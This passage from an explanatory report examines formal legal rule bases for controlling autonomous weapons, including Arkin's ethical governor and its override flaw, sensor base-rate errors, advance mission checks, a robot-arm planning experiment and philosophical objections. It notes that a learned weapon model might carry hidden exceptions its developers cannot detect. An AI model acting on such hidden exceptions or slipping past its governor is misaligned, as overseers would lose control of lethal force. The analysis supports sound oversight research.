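An answer usually depends on several rules. In the case of the shells without a warning, the engine gets its prohibition from c2, c3, c5, c9, r11 and the priority r11 > r10. If each of these six entries has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is:

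```
0.95^6  =  0.735
```

The table repeats the calculation for other accuracies and longer chains of reasoning.

| Accuracy of each entry | 6 entries | 20 entries | 50 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26.2% | 1.2% | Below 0.1% |
| 95% | 73.5% | 35.8% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 81.8% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 95.1% |

For a 99% chance that all of 20 entries are right, each needs an accuracy of about 99.95%.

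The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one entry does not change the chance of a mistake in another. Real errors tend to cluster. For example, an engineer who misunderstands "medical unit" will probably get several rules wrong. With the same average accuracy, clustering leaves more answers free of errors than the table shows, but one misunderstanding can cause errors throughout a chapter.

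A wrong entry also doesn't always produce a wrong answer. For example, deleting r12 > r9 didn't change the answer in any of the four hospital cases. But the calculation leaves out errors in the facts and rules the team forgot to write. It therefore supports testing whole answers as well as single rules, but it can't predict an engine's error rate.

### Retesting after an amendment

When a manual changes, source tags identify the rules to review first. The team should still rerun every stored query and compare the old and new answers, because a new exception can affect rules from other chapters.

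Lawyers should update the expected answers before the engine runs, since otherwise it is tempting to accept whatever the new version produces. For the 2023 revision of the American manual, for example, one query could be whether a commander who is considering an attack on a house, and has no information about its use, must presume that it is protected. For an attack in 2022, the engine should find no such duty under the American rules, and for one in 2024 it should derive the duty from r2. Both queries should stay in the set, as the old rules stay in the rule base.

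Every changed answer then needs an explanation. If the amendment accounts for it, the lawyer approves the new answer. If it doesn't, the new rule has probably interfered with an old one. An amendment that changes no answers is also suspicious, since the new rule may never fire or the test set may contain no case that it affects.

The new rule may also be redundant. Furbach and colleagues describe a check for this in standard deontic logic. The engineer adds the negation of the new rule to the old rules and runs the prover. If the prover finds a contradiction, the new rule already followed from the old ones. A lawyer should then ask why the drafters thought they needed the new rule, because the old rules may be stricter than the text they came from.

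## Connecting the rules to a machine that acts

Even after a rule base passes its tests, it only answers queries. To limit what a machine does, the rule base also needs facts from the machine's sensors, a proposed action to check, and a fixed response to each possible answer.

Take the hospital h again. The machine's control software proposes `attack(h)`, and its sensors report facts such as `under_fire_from(h)`, each with some degree of certainty. In the engine, a fact is either present or absent, so someone has to set a threshold for each predicate before the mission. A report below the threshold doesn't become a fact. For a weapon, cautious responses to the engine's answers would be:

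| Engine's answer | Response |
|---|---|
| `[F] attack(h)` | Block the attack, report the rule and the facts behind it, and make a new plan |
| `[P] attack(h)` | Go on to the remaining checks, such as the choice of weapon |
| Neither | Hold fire, then look again or ask a person |
| No answer in time | Hold fire |

Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, add the requirement that each constraint be a yes-or-no question that a supervisor, a simulation or the vehicle's own sensors can answer, such as whether the vehicle is outside a hazardous area. The question "Is the expected harm excessive?" meets this requirement only if a person answers it. When one of their underwater vehicles faces a legal problem, such as an enemy submarine escaping into a marine reserve that the vehicle may not enter, it either gives up the mission and returns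 to base or refers the decision to its commander.

### The ethical governor

In 2009, Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology built a simulated prototype of the ethical governor that Arkin had proposed earlier. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines at a safe speed. The ethical governor sits between a robot's control software and its weapons, and it can block any lethal action the software proposes.

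The prototype stored each norm as a record. This is one of them, slightly shortened:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition (the alternative is obligation) |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | A text forbidding attacks on cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Logical form | `TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark` |

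Another field sorts the records into classes, such as proportionality, and affects only the order in which the program applies them. Norms from the law of war go into a permanent store, which nobody can change without two people's permission. The rules of engagement go into a separate store for the current mission.

The text in this record forbids attacking cultural property, but the formula below it blocks an attack on any recognized target near such property. The engineer's rule is stricter than the text, which may be sensible for a machine that drops bombs. The formulas are in propositional logic, with no superiority relation. The record for hospitals repeats the treaty's general prohibition but omits the exception in Article 19, so the governor would block an attack on a hospital even if soldiers were firing from it.

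When the control software proposes an attack, the governor goes through these steps:

1. It turns the sensor data into statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone" (the area where the mission's orders allow attacks).
2. It evaluates every active prohibition. If the formula of any of them is true, it blocks the attack.
3. It evaluates the active obligations. If none is true, it blocks the attack as well.
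4. It searches for a weapon and a release point that break no prohibition and keep the expected damage acceptable. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

It repeats the evaluation in every control cycle, because the target and the people around it may move.

The third step makes the governor stricter than a rule base that only requires permission. Rule r3 permits attacks on enemy combatants in general, but the governor also requires an order that covers this particular kind of target. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that this requirement makes it easier to hold someone responsible. Before the mission, their companion program requires the operator to read every obligation to fire, tick a box to accept each one, and then type his or her name to accept responsibility for the mission.

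The requirement also makes some omissions harmless, because the weapon does not fire if an engineer forgets to enter an obligation. Forgetting a prohibition is still dangerous, because the weapon can then fire at anything an obligation covers. The obligations also have to be narrow, since an order to engage every convoy gives the machine none of the discretion a soldier would keep.

#### Two simulated missions

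The team tested the governor on a simulated drone whose control software tried to attack every enemy it recognized. In the first scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The program counted the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the formula in the table was true and the governor blocked the attack.

In the second, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition applied to the convoy itself, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" was true. The governor then searched for a release point for a 500-pound bomb. It rejected points from which the bomb would have damaged the hospital or the apartment building, and chose one that spared both but might have killed the people in the taxi.

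A fixed table determined whether it could accept those deaths. The convoy had a military necessity of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and at that level the table allowed low collateral damage. At level 1 it allowed none, and at level 5 it allowed even high damage. The team called these values purely hypothetical. In effect, the table defines "excessive", and someone has to write that definition before the mission.

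The search procedure can approve a weapon without comparing it with the alternatives, although the duty to take all feasible precautions requires that comparison. It starts with the most effective weapon, finds the release point where that weapon would do the least damage, and tries another weapon only if that damage is unacceptable. The drone also carried Hellfire missiles, which the program assumed could harm civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. Because the bomb passed, the governor did not try the missiles. They might still have been the wrong choice, since their assumed effectiveness against a small convoy was 20%, compared with 90% for the bomb.

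Very few norms settled these two cases. The published account lists three relevant prohibitions (on attacking outside the mission boundaries, attacking cultural property and attacking civilian hospitals) and quotes one obligation. The prototype contained more norms, but the account doesn't list or count them. The account also treats accurate target recognition as a major assumption. The design includes a certainty value and a threshold for each kind of target, but the drone identified the enemy correctly in both scenarios. The simulation showed that the parts of the governor worked together when the facts were right.

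#### Overriding the governor

Arkin and colleagues let an operator reverse the governor's decision. The software combines the two settings with an "exclusive or", which gives these results:

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Can fire |
| May fire | Off | Can fire |
| May fire | On | Cannot fire |

Two people must give coded authorization to override the governor and make the weapon fire, and the system notifies military lawyers and international authorities. A single operator can stop the weapon from firing without giving an explanation. The paper suggests that it may be wise to leave out the override that makes the weapon fire.

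If the table is taken literally, an override meant to stop an attack can later allow one. Suppose an operator switches the override on to stop an attack on a convoy. The convoy then drives up to a hospital, and in the next cycle the governor's setting changes to "do not fire". The override is still on, so the weapon can now fire. Separate controls for stopping and forcing an attack would remove the problem, provided the stop control always prevailed.

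### A correct rule with a wrong fact

The governor's assumption about recognition matters because a correct rule applied to a wrong fact gives a wrong answer, even though the proof is valid. For example, rule r12 permits troops to return fire at a hospital, so its answer depends on whether `under_fire_from(h)` is true.

Suppose patrols often take fire near a hospital, but the shots come from the hospital itself in only 1% of these incidents. An acoustic sensor locates the source. When the fire does come from the hospital, the sensor reports this 95% of the time. When it comes from somewhere else, the sensor wrongly names the hospital 5% of the time. For 10,000 incidents, these invented figures give:

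| Real source of the fire | Sensor names the hospital | Sensor names another place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Elsewhere | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

If each report becomes a fact, the engine derives `[P] attack(h)` 590 times, and in 495 of those cases nobody is firing from the hospital. The probability that the fact is true, given the report, is:

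```
0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05)  =  0.161
```

So about 84% of the permissions are wrong, although the rule is correct and the sensor is right 95% of the time. An engineer who enters the sensor's accuracy as the certainty of the fact would compare 95% with the threshold, but the correct figure is 16%, the probability that the fact is true when the sensor reports it.

Requiring a second source to agree reduces the number of wrong permissions. Suppose a camera reports muzzle flashes in 90% of the true cases and 2% of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Requiring both leaves about 86 correct permissions and 10 wrong ones, so the fact is true in about 90% of the cases where the engine uses it. However, r12 now fails to give the patrol permission in 14 or 15 of the 100 incidents where the hospital really is the source. The errors may also not be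 independent if the enemy is trying to deceive both sensors.

For other predicates, the dangerous error is a missed fact. If a classifier misses four in every hundred surrenders, r3 still applies to those soldiers and the engine permits the attack. A safer version of r3 for a machine would have an extra premise, such as `surrender_ruled_out(x)`, which something or someone has to establish before the rule applies. The thresholds should therefore require strong evidence for facts that help permit an attack but accept weak evidence for facts that prevent one.

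### Checking the orders in advance

The Naval Postgraduate School in California has spent decades on a different approach, in which people and software check a machine's orders before it leaves. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes the method, called the Mission Execution Ontology.

The orders form a flow chart of goals, such as "search area A" or "meet the other vessel". Each goal ends in one of three outcomes: success, failure or an exception. An exception means that continuing would break a constraint. Each outcome leads to a specified next goal. If the chart has no loops, a person can go through every possible sequence at a desk, playing the part of the vehicle. A mission with five goals has at most 3⁵ = 243 sequences of outcomes, and one with eight has at most 6,561.

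The ontology uses a description logic to define missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, and the relations between them. For example, a mission has to start with exactly one goal, and a constraint on the whole mission applies to every goal in it. The most useful rule for a weapon is that a vehicle can perform a mission only if it can carry out all the goals and identify violations of all the constraints. If a constraint forbids attacking hospital ships and the drone can't recognize one, the software rejects the assignment.

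This check covers only whether the vehicle has the ability, and it relies on what someone has entered. A sensor that recognizes hospital ships 60% of the time would pass if an engineer listed it as suitable. The ontology also doesn't contain the law of war. It can find contradictions and gaps in the orders, but orders with no constraint about hospital ships could still be coherent.

Brutzman and colleagues worked through four missions: recovering a sailor fallen overboard, tracking a lifeboat, defending a merchant ship from pirates, and responding to a decoy. They derived four levels of qualification for unmanned systems from these missions. The lowest covers lifesaving work close to the ship, and the highest covers lethal force where an enemy uses deception.

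In the decoy mission, an adversary makes a hospital ship appear to give off the electronic signals of a warship. In one version, a swarm of drones reacts to the signals immediately and attacks, which the report counts as a war crime. In the other, the orders require the drones to compare the signals with other evidence about the ship's identity and to get a human's authorization for lethal force, so they don't attack and start looking for the real enemy. The example is a good argument for the second set of orders, but its designers wrote both outcomes into the flow charts, so it doesn't measure how often a crew would detect the deception. Brutzman's undated project summary, also titled *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, mentions demonstrations of the ontology in tests and simulation, and plans for field experiments.

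The school's researchers chose flow charts partly because of their experience with an early underwater vehicle, Phoenix, which derived its actions from rules in Prolog. It worked at sea, but they concluded that nobody could prove such missions correct in general. This is a serious objection to using a logic like the deontic cognitive event calculus to control a weapon. The objection is weaker for defeasible deontic logic with a finite list of people and objects, where the engine always finishes. Exhaustive testing is still harder than for a flow chart, because twelve yes-or-no facts give 4,096 possible situations and thirty give more than a billion.

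Advance checks also leave much of the recognition problem unsolved, because the vehicle still has to notice during the mission when it is about to break a constraint. The risk that it will fail to notice is greater for a drone over a town than underwater, where Brutzman and colleagues consider operations relatively safe because there are few civilians and nautical charts show most seabed structures.

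### ASIMOV and readiness levels

DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is meant to measure machines rather than control them. Its stated aim is to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. Arkin and colleagues propose Autonomy Readiness Levels for this purpose in their paper on reliably ethical weapon systems.

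A system gets a score for each of the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI. A 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, and a 1 means that it meets the minimum legal standard as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers stand for percentage improvements over that minimum, and optional letters record ethical abilities beyond the law. The final levels depend on three assessments:

- **Ethical difficulty** describes the task, and the evaluators score it before any simulation.
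- **Ethical capability** describes the system on paper, including its design and its record of testing, and they score this in advance too.
- **Ethical activity** is what the system does in simulation, over many variants of the same mission.

An ethics knowledge graph connects the evidence to the scores. It starts with the claim that the weapon acts ethically, which nobody can test directly, and divides it into narrower claims until each one can be checked against something observable. Engineers use similar structures, called assurance cases, to argue that an aircraft or a reactor is safe. The paper's graph is still under development.

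The planned tests reuse the 2009 scenario of the convoy, the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. The simulator is to record what the system's sensors identify as well as how the system reasons about the attack, so evaluators could detect recognition errors, which the earlier simulation excluded by assumption. The paper reports no test results.

The scale needs more definition. An act is normally either legal or illegal, and the paper doesn't specify what a system rated, say, 20% above the legal minimum would do better. It also doesn't specify how to score a system that acts lawfully in 999 variants of a mission but bombs the hospital in one. Averaging the scores would hide the bombing, which is the most important result.

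### Robot laws in a planner

A civilian experiment from September 2026 provides some of the measurements that the military work lacks. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) put rules written in defeasible deontic logic into the planner of a simulated robot arm. The arm pushes a cube across a nine-cell grid to a goal on the opposite side. The rules forbid entering the centre cell, but a green sign permits it. The cube must first visit a yellow cell to get a green sign.

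A learned model predicts the result of each possible push from a camera image and the arm's position, and another program reads the cube's predicted position from that result. The planner never receives the cube's true position, so the legal engine applies the rules to the predicted one, and the planner discards pushes predicted to break them. Each version of the robot made 400 runs, and a run counted as lawful only if no part of the cube entered a forbidden cell.

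| Version | Reached the goal | Lawful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rules | 99.8% | About 11% |
| Treats each violation as a cost | 95.8% | About 45% |
| Discards unlawful pushes | 66.2% | 64.7% |
| Discards them, with a 4 cm safety margin | Higher than without the margin | 88.7% |
| Discards them, with perfect perception | Not compared here | 93% |

The rules clearly changed the robot's behaviour, but more than a third of the runs in the basic law-abiding version still broke the law. Perception errors caused most of these violations, since giving the same planner the true positions raised the share of lawful runs to 93%. The average position error was 3.1 cm, and a 9 cm cube in the middle of a 13.3 cm cell has only about 2.2 cm to spare on each side, so an average error was enough to turn a lawful push into a violation. One error in a hundred was 19 cm or more, which is wider than a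 cell. A safety margin big enough to cover those errors would leave almost no room to move the cube.

The errors also triggered duties that didn't apply. One contrary-to-duty rule says that if the cube is in the forbidden cell, the robot must move it out. The engine derived this duty 129 times for the basic law-abiding version, and in 68 of those cases (53%) the cube wasn't in that cell. A count of violations would miss these false duties, because the robot was repairing a breach it hadn't committed.

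Under a red sign, one rule in the experiment requires the cube to be in the centre and another forbids it, and neither has priority. A further rule turns this unresolved conflict into a duty to stop moving. Stopping is sensible for a robot arm, but it wouldn't work for an aircraft in flight.

In a second test, the researchers added a rule mid-run requiring the cube to return to its starting cell. At that moment, the cube was in the centre in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of these a green sign had allowed it to be there until the change revoked that permission. The robot moved the cube to a lawful cell by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. New rules of engagement could put a machine in the same position, so an amendment needs a provision for machines already doing something it forbids.

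Legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while the planner took 12.5 seconds per action, so the reasoning barely slowed the robot down. But the rule base was tiny, and a manual with thousands of rules would take longer.

The final measurement concerns what it means to obey a rule. "Keep out of the centre cell" could apply to the midpoint of the cube or to all of it, and to its whole path or only to the places where it comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues rescored the basic law-abiding version's 400 runs under each reading of that one rule:

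| What must stay out of the cell | Along the whole path | At rest |
|---|---|---|
| The cube's midpoint | 94.8% lawful | 97.8% lawful |
| Any part of the cube | 65.5% lawful | 83.3% lawful |

The robot did the same things in all four cases. A military version of this choice is whether to count a bomb that lands in the street and breaks a hospital's windows as an attack on the hospital. The 2009 governor used a radius for structural damage to handle a similar question. Readiness levels would also depend on such choices, so two laboratories could give the same weapon different scores. Waldner and colleagues recommend that each rule come with the measurement its drafters intended. In a military rule base, the source tag would be a natural place to record it.

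## What formal rules leave out

Specifying how to measure compliance with a rule helps only if someone has written the rule. Besides setting rules, military texts teach values and appeal to conscience. Some critics argue that even ordinary legal rules lose something essential when a machine applies them.

### Values and character

*The Soldier's Guide* (US Army, 2004) opens with seven Army values: loyalty, duty, respect, selfless service, honor, integrity and personal courage. Under each one, the Army lists the conduct it expects. Most of the list for loyalty can be written as rules:

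| Instruction, in short | Formal version | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Put the Constitution first, then the Army, the unit and yourself | Priorities between obligations | Very little |
| Finish all tasks with your unit | An obligation | The faithfulness that finishing the tasks is supposed to show |
| Carry out tough orders without personal criticism | An obligation to obey (r16) and a prohibition on criticizing | The duty, stated later in the chapter, to tell superiors when something is wrong |
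| Defend soldiers against unfair treatment | An obligation | The meaning of "unfair" |

The formal version leaves out loyalty. The Army describes it as believing in and devoting yourself to something or someone, but a soldier who despises his unit could satisfy all four rules. This hardly matters for a drone, which doesn't need to be devoted, but it matters more if someone presents the rule base as a full account of what the Army asks of its members.

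The seven values are also equally important, as Kem (2006) stresses in *The Use of the "Ethical Triangle" in Military Ethical Decision Making*. If an engineer encoded them as rules of equal strength, the engine would reach no conclusion whenever two of them conflicted.

Formal rules also have trouble with acts beyond duty. In October 1918, an American battalion commander in France hesitated to order a runner across a field under artillery and machine-gun fire. Private Parker Dunn volunteered, died on the way, and posthumously received the Medal of Honor. He would have broken no rule by staying behind, so a logic with only [O], [F] and [P] would assign [P] to both volunteering and not volunteering. An engineer could add a fourth mark for heroic acts, but someone would still have to decide which acts deserve it.

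#### The checkpoint

The handbook also teaches soldiers to choose between courses of action by testing each one against the rules, its likely effects, the circumstances, and a "gut check" of whether it feels right and builds character. A rule base can do the first test, and programs that weigh consequences can help with the second if someone supplies the predictions. Conditional priorities cover part of the third, but the gut check has no formal counterpart.

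Sometimes the first test is enough. In one of the handbook's examples, a guard catches two friends climbing into the motor pool as a shortcut to a club. Unit rules require anyone who goes there after hours to report to the sergeant of the guard. The Army's answer is to take them to the sergeant, and a rule base could derive that from this one requirement.

Another example is much harder. Two days after a suicide car bomb killed four soldiers at a checkpoint, a large civilian vehicle speeds towards a different one. The rules of engagement allow deadly force if an approaching vehicle appears to be a suicide bomber:

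```
r27:  appears_suicide_bomber(x)  ⇒  [P] attack(x)
```

The Army lists four options: do nothing, call headquarters, disable or destroy the vehicle, or block it with an armoured vehicle. Rule r27 permits the third but doesn't rank it above the others. In the handbook's account, the commander orders a warning shot, then a shot into the radiator, and finally tells the platoon to stop the vehicle. The platoon's guns destroy the vehicle, which held no explosives, and kill or wound many of the civilians inside.

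An engineer could encode part of that reasoning, such as a rule requiring a warning shot before any attack. The Army wants soldiers to think such cases through before the mission, which is a good reason to write down as much as possible. But the Army also calls ethical reasoning an art and "not a science", and says it improves with character and experience.

Kem, who wrote at the Army's staff college, objects to an earlier version of this procedure because it puts the rules before the options. Kem would list the options first, test them against principles, consequences and virtues, and then look for an option nobody had considered. A rule base helps little with that last step. It can reject a bad plan, but it can't suggest blocking the road unless someone has already given the planner that action.

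### The Martens clause

Treaties can't anticipate every weapon or situation. In cases the written rules don't cover, the Martens clause keeps people under the protection of international law as it results from established usage, "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience". The clause first appeared in the preamble to a Hague Convention of 1899. It is named after Professor von Martens, who read out the declaration it was based on, as Ticehurst (2025) explains in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*.

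The clause is still in use. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, reproduced in the ICRC's treaty database, contain a version for states that withdraw from them. A UN expert group on autonomous weapons restates the clause in its draft text, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025).

A direct translation might look like this:

```
r28:  ¬covered_by_treaty(a), against_public_conscience(a)  ⇒  [F] do(s, a)
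```

The engine could settle the first premise with a default, as it did for unheeded warnings. The second is harder because it depends on the public conscience. An opinion poll could measure what people in one country think this year, but that isn't obviously the same thing. A person has to judge whether the premise holds and enter the answer.

An engineer can encode the clause's other effect. According to the ICRC, the clause means that people affected by war are never completely without protection, even when no treaty covers their situation. So the engine must not infer that an act is lawful because no treaty forbids it. A rule base from 1990, for example, would have had no specific rule against lasers designed to blind soldiers, because states adopted that ban only in 1995. The right output would have been "no rule found", with a referral to a lawyer.

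### Four concerns beyond legality

An attack can be legal and still be a bad idea. Arkin and colleagues name four ethical concerns that an autonomous weapon could take into account in addition to the law:

| Concern | What it asks | A rule someone could write | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour | Would a lawful attack disgrace the force? | Do not attack funerals | Dishonourable acts that nobody listed |
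| Effects after the war | Will the attack create new enemies or leave civilians without services? | Get approval before destroying a power plant | Resentment that builds up over years |
| The soldier's dilemma | Is there another way when every choice is bad, as with armed children? | Do not shoot a child if a safe alternative exists | Cases with no safe alternative |
| Double intention | Is the attacker actively trying to reduce civilian harm, and accepting the cost? | Choose the plan with the fewest expected civilian deaths that still achieves the aim | How much cost to accept |

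Double intention is the easiest to formalize. This principle, from the philosopher Michael Walzer, goes further than the doctrine of double effect by requiring the attacker to reduce even unintended harm. For the ammunition depot beside the flats, it would favour waiting until mid-morning, when most residents are out, even at some extra risk to the attacker's own troops. A program can compare the plans, but a person has to set the limit on that risk.

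Honour is the hardest principle to express as a formal rule. The 2009 governor blocked an attack on the soldiers at the funeral only because they were in a cemetery. If the funeral had been in an open field inside the kill zone, the governor's formula on cultural property would not have applied. Adding a rule about funerals would fix this case but not other questions of honour.

The letters that Arkin and colleagues would add to a weapon's legal score don't quite match this list. They include one for the justice of going to war but none for the effects after the war.

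### Does following the law require understanding it?

Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that legal rules themselves are harder for machines than they look. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) The argument assumes that a morally acceptable weapon must at least be able to follow the law of war. Schieman, of the US Military Academy, then describes four difficulties:

- **The concept of law.** Law contains commands, permissions and rules that define a practice, and their authority has different sources. A child easily grasps that disobeying a parent differs from breaking a rule of chess, but a programmer has to represent the difference explicitly.
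- **Variety.** Some rules prescribe one specific act in one specific situation. Others are so abstract that they determine many narrower rules.
- **Meaning.** Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" at sea and in the air. Whether the duty is strict or lax depends almost entirely on the word "reasonable", which different communities may understand differently.
- **Reasoning across the whole law.** The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". The US Army's 1956 manual reads this as also forbidding a reward for an enemy "dead or alive", which few readers would guess from the text.

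Formal methods already handle part of this. They use source tags to record where a rule's authority comes from, and they keep constitutive rules separate from norms. A lawyer can work out the connection between treachery and rewards once, and an engineer can encode it, but the engine can't find the next such connection by itself.

Schieman gives an example from counterinsurgency, where rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked civilian vehicles even when these seemed to be collecting the wounded, because insurgents also used such vehicles to recover weapons. Medical transport is protected so that the wounded can get help, and that reason still applies to the people inside. An engine would apply whichever rule had priority, and its proof would not show that it had set this purpose aside.

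Schieman concludes only that the technical requirements are hard to meet, and treats whether a machine could meet them as an empirical question. The difficulties matter much less in clear cases. A machine doesn't need a theory of law to follow a rule against shooting someone a human has confirmed is a prisoner, so even a small set of prohibitions could prevent some of the worst violations.

#### Acting lawfully without following rules

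An obvious objection is that only behaviour matters, so if a weapon never attacks civilians, it makes no difference whether it follows a rule. Schieman has some sympathy for this view but gives two replies.

The first reply draws on the philosopher Paul Boghossian, who holds that an agent follows a rule only if accepting the rule explains what the agent does. Someone typing in an office with shoes on complies with an imaginary rule about footwear without following it. Similarly, a model trained on examples of lawful attacks might learn something close to the ban on targeting civilians, but with unintended exceptions, and its developers might be unable to tell. The second reply is that learned models struggle outside their training data. This reply is weaker now because models have improved greatly since Schieman wrote, but the worry about hidden exceptions remains.

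Both replies count against purely learned systems more than against explicit rules. If a governor blocks an attack because of r9, a reviewer can see that r9 was the reason, and the block protects the patients whether or not the program "accepts" r9 in Boghossian's sense.

Another objection is that people fail too. In his 2009 book, Arkin cites a US Army survey in which soldiers returning from Iraq expressed permissive attitudes to abuse and torture, and argues that a machine only has to do better than human soldiers. Schieman answers that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it requires. That understanding matters for blaming and retraining them, but only a comparison of soldiers' and machines' conduct could show whether a machine would harm more civilians.

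### Does legal judgement have to be human?

Asaro (2012), a philosopher who co-founded a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that better performance wouldn't settle whether machines should make life-and-death decisions at all. He treats that question as separate from whether they could make such decisions acceptably well.

Asaro's argument has three main premises. First, law is incomplete, and applying it always takes interpretation, unlike applying the rules of chess. Second, the law of war addresses human beings and requires them to consider the lives at stake. Third, a commander can delegate authority to kill only to someone who can bear responsibility for it, and a machine can't. Asaro concludes that a person must make an informed decision before each use of lethal force, however accurate the machine is.

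Asaro illustrates the first premise with the rule on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. Guidance from the ICRC sets three requirements, which fit on one line:

```
c16:  reaches_harm_threshold(a), direct_causation(a), belligerent_nexus(a)
                                    ⇒  direct_participation(a)
```

The line correctly requires all three conditions, but deciding whether each one is met takes judgement. A camera might record the same scene whether a shopkeeper shoots at soldiers to help the enemy or because they are about to murder his family. Only the first act has a belligerent nexus, meaning that he designed it to support one side and harm the other. The second is defence against unlawful violence.

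This supports keeping a person involved, but it doesn't by itself show that a machine could never judge the shopkeeper's motives. Asaro also wrote that no known computer system could draw insight from contradictory perspectives. That claim is weaker now that language models can set out the arguments for conflicting readings of a law. The case for a ban therefore depends mostly on the premises about responsibility and respect for human life.

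The UN expert group's draft supports part of this, stating that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". On that view, the rule `[F] attack(h)` inside a drone is a means by which its commanders try to meet their legal duties, rather than a legal duty of the drone itself.

People who judge weapons by their results will probably reject Asaro's conclusion. If a machine reliably killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, they would say that insisting on a human decision leads to more civilian deaths. Asaro's answer is to use the machine as an adviser. This works when there is time to consult it, but is less convincing when a missile is seconds away or the enemy has jammed the radio link.

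Most uses of a rule base are therefore compatible with the conclusion. Asaro explicitly accepts advisory systems, such as software that checks a plan for a staff officer. A governor that can only block attacks also seems compatible with the principle, as long as a person decides on every attack it lets through. But Asaro requires that person to have time, training and enough information. Without them, someone who approves a stream of targets by pressing a button may be no better than an automaton.

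### A right answer that no program can always find

The third argument is mathematical. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) develops four versions of the trolley problem. In the first, every choice hurts someone. In the second, you could shoot a villain who is about to divert the trolley, but she may change her mind. In the third, she pulls the lever, but you don't know that the switch has rusted solid. In these three cases, there is either no right choice or no way to recognize it.

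The fourth version removes those excuses. The villain, apparently reformed, has written the software for a new railway switch and hands over the complete source code. A robot must detain her if any possible input would make the software send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. The code always determines the right answer, but no program can find that answer in every case.

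The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing's work in 1936 led to the result that no program can solve it for all cases. Suppose a program A could. Someone could then write a second program that uses A to predict whether a program will stop when it receives its own code, and does the opposite. Given its own code, this second program would stop if it doesn't stop, and run forever if it does. This is a contradiction, so A can't exist.

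Englert and colleagues connect this to the railway. For any program B and input y, the villain could write this controller:

```
on an input of length n:
    run B on y for n steps
    if B has stopped:   send the train onto the closed track
    otherwise:          leave the switch alone
```

The controller is dangerous on some input exactly when B eventually stops on y. A robot that could judge every such controller could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. This holds even though each run of the controller is short, because the robot has to consider inputs of every length.

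In the military version, terrorists tamper with the software of self-driving convoys. Drones must read each convoy's code and use deadly force if, and only if, the code is malicious. For the same reason, no drone can always judge the code correctly.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only if the machine must judge arbitrary software and be right every time. Englert and colleagues concede that the hard cases may be rare and artificial, and they make no claim about whether people could do better. Most questions in the law of war aren't about what an unknown program might do on infinitely many inputs. An engine running the hospital rules on a finite list of people and objects, for example, always finishes.

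Limiting the inputs also removes the logical impossibility. If the railway switch accepts only 40-bit signals, a tester could in principle run all 2⁴⁰ of them, or about 1.1 trillion, though that might take too long in practice.

#### Declining to answer

A machine can avoid giving a wrong answer by giving none. Englert and colleagues count this as a failure, because a robot that kept checking could leave an innocent engineer in detention forever. How much harm the delay does depends on what happens in the meantime. A drone that holds fire until it has an answer won't destroy a harmless convoy, but it may let a malicious one crash. For weapons, the presumption that people and objects are protected favours holding fire.

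An authority could also avoid the halting problem by making the producer supply the evidence. Englert and colleagues recommend that the makers of intelligent machines submit a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the two match. Finding such a proof may be hard or impossible, but checking one is routine. The authority would reject some harmless software because its makers couldn't prove it safe. The proof also wouldn't show whether the specification matched the law.

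The paper also warns that governments could misuse its theorem to excuse an unlawful attack as a provably unavoidable error. That excuse would rarely work, since hardly any real attack depends on an undecidable question.

### When silence looks like permission

A partial rule base can catch clear violations, but operators who have seen it do so may start to treat every attack it lets through as approved.

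Some invented figures show how this could do harm. Out of 1,000 proposed attacks, 100 are unlawful. Military lawyers working alone find 90 of them. An engine finds 80, and the lawyers can still find 90% of those it misses:

| Who checks | Unlawful attacks that go ahead |
|---|---|
| Lawyers alone | 10 |
| Engine, then lawyers | 2 |
| Engine alone | 20 |

Using the engine alongside the lawyers prevents eight unlawful attacks that the lawyers would have missed. If the lawyers stop checking because the engine seems reliable, there are twice as many unlawful attacks as there would be without it. The real benefit of using both would probably be smaller, because the attacks that an engine misses are likely to include unusual ones that lawyers also find difficult.

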